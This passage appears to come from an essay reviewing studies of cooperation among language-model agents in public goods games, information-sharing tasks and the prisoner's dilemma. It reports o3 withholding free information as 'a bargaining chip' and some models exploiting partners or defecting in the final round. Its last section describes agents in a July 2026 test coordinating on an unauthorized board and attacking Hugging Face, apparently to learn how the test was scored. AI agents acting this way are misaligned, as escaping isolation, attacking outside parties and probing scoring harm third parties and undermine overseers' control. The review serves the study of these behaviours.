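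Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in the human experiment the game was based on. GPT-4o contributed 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini only 5.4. o1-mini chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time. Its stated reason was that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff there. This was correct for a single round, but o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens a round, compared with GPT-4o's 48.1.

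GPT-4o almost never punished anyone, so the threat of punishment cannot explain much of its cooperation. It seems to have been already inclined to contribute, and the rewards its copies gave each other may have strengthened that inclination.

One comparison within the study complicates the conclusion that reasoning makes models less cooperative. As o3-mini's reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. But its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens a round, as it used more punishment relative to rewards. The high setting had only one run, so the trend is uncertain. If the trend is real, more reasoning made the model more willing to support cooperation but no better at profiting from it.

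### Helping when it is free

In all these games, a model that withholds its help may have a selfish reason. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks that required pieces of information held by other agents. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to cooperate and to maximize the revenue of the whole group.

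A simple program that requested, sent and submitted everything at once completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%. OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, a general measure of capability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16).

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the requests, a model only had to answer them and submit its tasks, which tested its willingness to help. When the system answered all the requests, the model only had to ask for information and submit its tasks, which tested its competence. These are some of the results, as percentages of the best possible score:

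| | Ordinary game | Automatic requests (willingness) | Automatic answers (competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| **o3-mini** | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31 | 86 | 26 |

In a game studied by Yadav and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to cooperate but not very competent, while o3 withheld information despite being competent. In its private notes, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", though the game had no market and nothing to bargain for. Explicit talk of withholding or leverage appeared in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

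The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, so it did not seem unwilling to cooperate. Its score may have fallen sharply because the automatic system sent it far more requests than it could handle.

When senders earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks, though still about half of the maximum. It could therefore cooperate much better when it gained from doing so. This fits the view that some models cooperate as a means to other goals, but it also shows that an instruction to help does not always give a model the aim of helping.

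### Developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 38 games and 25 models from seven developers. It found that the models differed little in how well they coordinated or anticipated other players, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

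Newer models did not consistently cooperate more or less than older ones. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Within a generation, larger models tended to cooperate more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, more than the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

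These results fit poorly with the essay's claim about human values. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing, so if models learned to cooperate from that writing, they should cooperate at similar rates. Affonso thinks the later stages of training, which differ between developers, shape how cooperative a model is, though he notes that his data cannot establish the cause.

The rates are also hard to compare because they depend on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. A model with these rates would cooperate in about 75% of rounds with a partner that cooperates in 80% of them (0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.045), but in only about 31% with a partner that cooperates in 30%. The nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, once for each combination, while the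 other 16 also played against each other. Different opponents may therefore explain part of the difference between large and small models.

Models' choices in the final round are better evidence of their disposition. The models knew that the prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds. Its payoffs matched those of the two firms that exchange data. Against an opponent that cooperates at first and then copies the model's previous move, a model that always cooperates earns 30 points. One that always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, and one that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32.

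Gemini 3 Pro came close to this last pattern, cooperating more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten. An agent that cooperates purely as a means should behave this way, and Bostrom warned of such a sudden stop on a much larger scale. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish it for defecting. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but says it may not have worked out what the last round implies.

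Reasoning models may also be better at distinguishing between dilemmas that look alike but have different incentives, according to preliminary evidence in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026). Their overall cooperation rates were more similar than those of earlier models, and their choices depended more on the other player's strategy. An agent that cooperates only when cooperation benefits it needs this skill, which an average cooperation rate would not show.

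### Copies, prompts and human text

In most of these experiments, a model played with copies of itself. In the lake simulation, too, all five agents run on one model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes. Playing with copies could lead even selfish agents to cooperate. Suppose your copy makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, and you treat your choice as evidence about the copy's, as some decision theorists recommend. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then yields 3*r* and defecting yields *r* + 5(1 − *r*), so cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

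A model could therefore cooperate with its copies and cheat strangers. This makes the mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 more informative. In those groups, o1 took advantage of its more generous partner.

Small changes in the set-up can also matter more than the choice of model. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see one past round and in 25% when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time, however many past rounds it could see. It was also the most generous model in the game with punishments. Yet in Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22% after its partner had defected. These games had different prompts and opponents, so it is hard to tell from them whether Llama-3.3-70B is a cooperative model.

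A model may play the prisoner's dilemma well because of what it has read, as with its answers about instrumental goals. Li and Shirado hid the number of rounds partly for this reason, and Affonso replaced the names of the options with neutral letters. In Piatti and colleagues' study, the models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, although the arithmetic was identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishing scenario is simpler because it involves only one quantity, but the models may also have read more about overfishing.

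A better test would change the incentives and keep everything else the same. *CoopEval* (2026) comes closer to this by studying mechanisms that can sustain cooperation in four social dilemmas. If a capable model cooperates more once an agreement becomes enforceable, and stops when it can no longer gain from cooperating, that would be evidence that it treats cooperation as a means to its other goals.

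### Learning with a partner that learns

Agents can also learn to cooperate without training on what people have written about it. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that bring more reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that treat each other as a fixed part of the world tend to learn to defect, because defecting brings more reward whatever the other does.

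This changes if you realize that your partner is learning from you. Suppose your cooperation would teach it to cooperate 90% of the time, and your defection would reduce this to 10% (these numbers are invented). Cooperating would eventually earn you 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 a round, while defecting would earn only 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. A selfish agent that looks far enough ahead should therefore cooperate, provided its partner keeps learning. If the partner stopped learning at 90%, defecting would earn 4.6 a round.

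*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that takes the other agents' learning into account. The agents see long histories of play, which contain traces of how their partners have changed. The paper also uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain when cooperation arises between selfish agents trained this way.

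Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents against many kinds of partner, which removed the need to build in assumptions about how partners learn. The agents could not rely on one memorized response, as they could with a single partner, so they had to work out from the play so far whom they were facing. They learned to adapt within a single game, which meant that others could influence them in turn.

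Both methods use self-interested agents and give them no special reward for cooperating. This is the closest experimental support for the claim that cooperation can emerge as a means to an agent's own goals. It also suggests that practising with many kinds of partners might prepare the engineers' system for a dispute whose parties it does not yet know.

But such a system would learn the best response to each partner, so it might end up like PrudentBot and defect against anyone who always cooperates. The result also depends on which partners the researchers choose, because an agent that trains only with such partners has no reason to learn to cooperate.

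### Coordination outside a game

During a test of their abilities in July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR inferred that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

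This is strong evidence that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it. It is much weaker evidence that they can negotiate, because the agents seem to have wanted the same information, and one agent could share it without losing it.

The incident also supports Dafoe and colleagues' warning about collusion, because the agents' cooperation with each other did not protect Hugging Face. The agents' motive is less certain than their number, because noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.
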